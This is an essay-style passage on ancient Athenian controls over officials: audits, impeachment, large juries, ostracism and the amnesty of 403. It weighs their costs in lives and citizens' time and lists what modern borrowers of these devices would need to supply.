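Almost no evidence survives for minor officials. Conover knows of only 17 contested audits in the history of the democracy, seven of them over bribery. At 1,200 officials a year, there must have been some 96,000 audits in the eighty years after 403 alone. Most of these may have gone smoothly, but ancient writers also had little interest in minor officials and would seldom have recorded the trial of a dishonest market inspector.

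Conover sees a faint improvement in the kind of bribery, if not the amount. On a slightly different count, generals were the defendants in seven of ten securely attested trials in the fifth century but only three of 31 in the fourth, when speakers and ambassadors took their place. Conover suggests that corruption shifted from commanders selling out campaigns to networks trading influence, which did less damage. The evidence for this is weak, because ten of the fourth-century speakers were defendants in one scandal, the Harpalus affair, and Conover warns that a single lost or surviving reference can alter such a trend.

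### Decisions

The Assembly's worst decisions are famous. It voted to invade Sicily, condemned the victors of Arginusae, and ordered a massacre at Mytilene that it only just stopped. Thucydides blamed the rule of amateurs, whom Pericles had restrained while he lived. Carugati and Ober think this explanation hides the faults in the institutions. They point out that the vote on Sicily broke the Assembly's own norm of deciding only what was on an agenda circulated beforehand. Historians cannot draw up a matching list of good decisions, because the disasters the Assembly avoided left little trace.

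Large juries could have made verdicts more accurate. Conover cites a calculation by the economist Bryan McCannon that the bigger juries in important public cases reduced the risk of error. That result depends on jurors being more often right than wrong. If they are more often wrong, a larger jury makes an error more likely. Rumour and grief can push most of a crowd towards the same mistake, as they did in the Assembly after Arginusae.

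The amnesty of 403 shows the Athenians at their best. They had energetically prosecuted people who collaborated with the oligarchy of 411, but after the much bloodier rule of the Thirty they mostly kept their promise not to prosecute. Although Spartan troops had imposed the amnesty, that does not explain why the Athenians went on obeying it. Gowder (2014), in *Democracy, Solidarity, and the Rule of Law*, argues that ordinary citizens had learned from the two coups that they could not resist the rich alone and that the law allowed them to act together. Gowder also maintains that Athens substantially achieved the rule of law throughout the democratic period. This is easier to accept for the years after 403, since the crowd at the Arginusae trial in 406 had shouted down a man for appealing to the law.

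### Lives and time

One drawback of Athens's controls was that they led to executions. Conover lists ten defendants impeached for bribery whose verdict and penalty historians know. The Athenians sentenced eight to death, acquitted one, and fined the general Timotheus 100 talents, nearly 70 per cent of the city's yearly income. Some of the condemned had already fled, including the envoy Philocrates. The historian Paul Cartledge notes that the people were extremely hard on the few officials they elected, and might execute a general for losing a key battle.

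Many of the convicted men had broken no law. Jennifer Roberts, whose study of Athenian accountability Conover summarises, concluded that most political convictions came from disagreement with a policy or disappointment with the results. An Athenian general could be executed for what would lose a modern minister a vote or an election.

The system also took a great deal of time. If 6,000 men attended forty half-day meetings of the Assembly each year, 2,000 jurors sat on 200 days, and the 500 councillors met on 250 days, they worked a total of 645,000 days. That averages three weeks to a month a year for each of the 21,000 to 30,000 citizens, not counting the work of other officials. Some of this was ordinary government, since the courts also settled private disputes, but few modern states ask nearly as much of their citizens.

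### A test for precautions

Lanni and Vermeule's framework helps to weigh these drawbacks. They treat the Athenian institutions as precautions, which guard against the worst political outcomes even if that means giving up some good ones. They say a precaution can fail by making the danger worse, by sacrificing too much else that people value, or by having no effect because nobody has a reason to use it as intended.

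Vermeule (2014), in *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, finds the same objections in American arguments about the constitution, from Alexander Hamilton to Supreme Court justices of the mid twentieth century. Vermeule adds that a precaution may be unnecessary if a later remedy would be enough. In Athens, a fine could recover stolen market fees but not a lost fleet. Turley (2015), reviewing Vermeule's book, rejects the proposal to abandon precautionary rules in constitutions but agrees that a constitution can be treated as a way to regulate political risks. Asking whether a later remedy would be enough is useful even to people who want to keep more precautions than Vermeule does.

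The table applies it to Athens. Lanni and Vermeule assessed selection by lot, short terms, shared boards, ostracism and the challenge for illegality, but not the other devices.

| Device | How it fares |
|---|---|
| Lot, short terms and shared boards | They lasted, and Athens limited the loss of skill by electing its generals and chief financial officials. |
| Entry check | It cost little, but it examined a man's standing and loyalty and ignored his competence. |
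| Regular vote on officials | Its mistakes did limited harm, because a court could give a man his post back. |
| Impeachment | It reached the most powerful men, but it cost lives and gave generals a reason to hide failure. |
| Ostracism | It could make domination more likely by removing one rival and leaving the other unopposed. |
| End-of-term audit | It covered almost everyone at a modest cost, but was futile against an official who did not leave. |
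| Challenge for illegality | Politicians made it a routine weapon, although two oligarchies thought it worth abolishing. |
| Volunteer prosecutor | He spared Athens a powerful public prosecutor, but tended to overlook officials who had no enemies. |

### How the parts relied on each other

Most of these devices would have worked badly alone. Audits needed fixed terms, as the case of Nicomachus showed. Short terms needed simple tasks, colleagues to share the work, and public slaves who remembered how things were done. The challenge for illegality needed a reliable text of the laws, which the Athenians lacked until they collected and republished them between 410 and 399 BC.

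Juries needed citizens who understood public office. If half the citizens over thirty had sat on the Council, and jurors were typical of them, a jury of 501 would have included about 250 men who had supervised officials. Jury service in turn prepared citizens to prosecute. *Life, Death, and Litigation in the Athenian Agora* says that Athenians of all sorts found it easy to go to court because so many of them had gained experience as jurors.

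Audits and impeachments also divided the work, with audits covering routine posts and impeachments covering men who had wide discretion and could do great harm before their terms ended. Conover found twelve securely attested impeachments for bribery, all against generals, ambassadors or public speakers and none against an official chosen by lot. A city that copied only the audit would have had little control over its most powerful men.

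Many Greek cities, including oligarchies, audited their officials. The historian Pierre Fröhlich gathered the evidence, mostly inscriptions, which covers about four centuries. At least five cities besides Athens made officials report their transactions every month. Fröhlich sometimes inferred too much, since a decree that praises an official's honesty does not prove that anyone had checked his books. But auditing was common enough that it cannot by itself explain why Athens did well.

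Outside Athens, special officials usually conducted the audit, and the wider citizen body seldom took part. Plato approved of auditing but not of popular juries, and in his imaginary city of Magnesia he assigned the audits to a few carefully selected men. Athens could leave the verdict to hundreds of ordinary citizens because so many of them had held office or sat in court before.

### Borrowing from an idealised city

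People who recommend Athenian methods often have a simplified Athens in mind. *The Athenian Democracy* (Lasagni, 2024) describes the Athens admired today as a product of modern needs. For most of the time since antiquity, political writers who wanted a Greek model chose Sparta and treated Athens as a warning against mob rule. Athens's reputation rose in the nineteenth century as historians studied its institutions, and twentieth-century thinkers such as Karl Popper and Hannah Arendt contrasted it favorably with totalitarian states.

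Lasagni begins with a scene from the television drama *The Good Wife* in which a character calls the Iowa caucuses old-style Athenian democracy because the voters do not use secret ballots, although Athenian jurors did use them. Lasagni still thinks it is legitimate to learn from Athens, but more from the many overlapping groups through which citizens governed than from symbols such as the allotment machine.

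Exclusion is a more serious objection. Atack (2024) warns in *Democracy Ancient and Modern?* that audiences may distrust a model that shut out women, immigrants and enslaved people. Ober concedes that the Greek idea of who could be a citizen now looks "so bounded as to be illegitimate". He answers with a thought experiment in which the citizens of an imaginary city, Demopolis, want security, prosperity and freedom from tyranny, and work out what rules would achieve these aims. If a rule would serve those aims, Athens's treatment of women is no reason to reject it.

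Some organisations already borrow in this way. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, says its guide to running them draws on Athenian practice as well as its own experience. Such assemblies, like the one that considered transport in the Cambridge area in 2019, mostly advise elected bodies, so their record is weak evidence that citizens chosen by lot could judge and punish officials.

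Ober's reply works better for some devices than for others. A lottery does not need slaves, but Athens relied on slaves for its permanent clerks and for some of its citizens' free time. Anyone who copies the Athenian system and wants the same results needs another source for that labour.

The Athenian controls protected citizens from their officials but did much less for people the citizens wronged. In 416 BC Athens attacked the island of Melos, which wanted to stay neutral, and later killed its men and enslaved its women and children. The generals were carrying out the policy of the citizens who would later judge them, so their audits gave the Melians no protection.

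Anyone who copies these devices must supply anew several things that Athens had, and at least one that it lacked:

- Paid time for the people who judge. Three obols a day was enough for some Athenians, but most modern workers would need their wages replaced.
- Permanent staff who know the work and can disagree with their superiors. They would need secure pay and legal protection, which Athenian public slaves did not have.
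- Written rules, and records that the officials under review cannot alter or withhold.
- Judges who understand the office. A borrower without Athenian rotation would have to train them deliberately.
- Some hold over officials after they leave.
- Accusers who can see the evidence and have a reason to come forward.
- A way for outsiders to be heard when a decision puts them at risk. The Melians could argue with the Athenian generals, but they had no vote in the Assembly and no court to which they could appeal.
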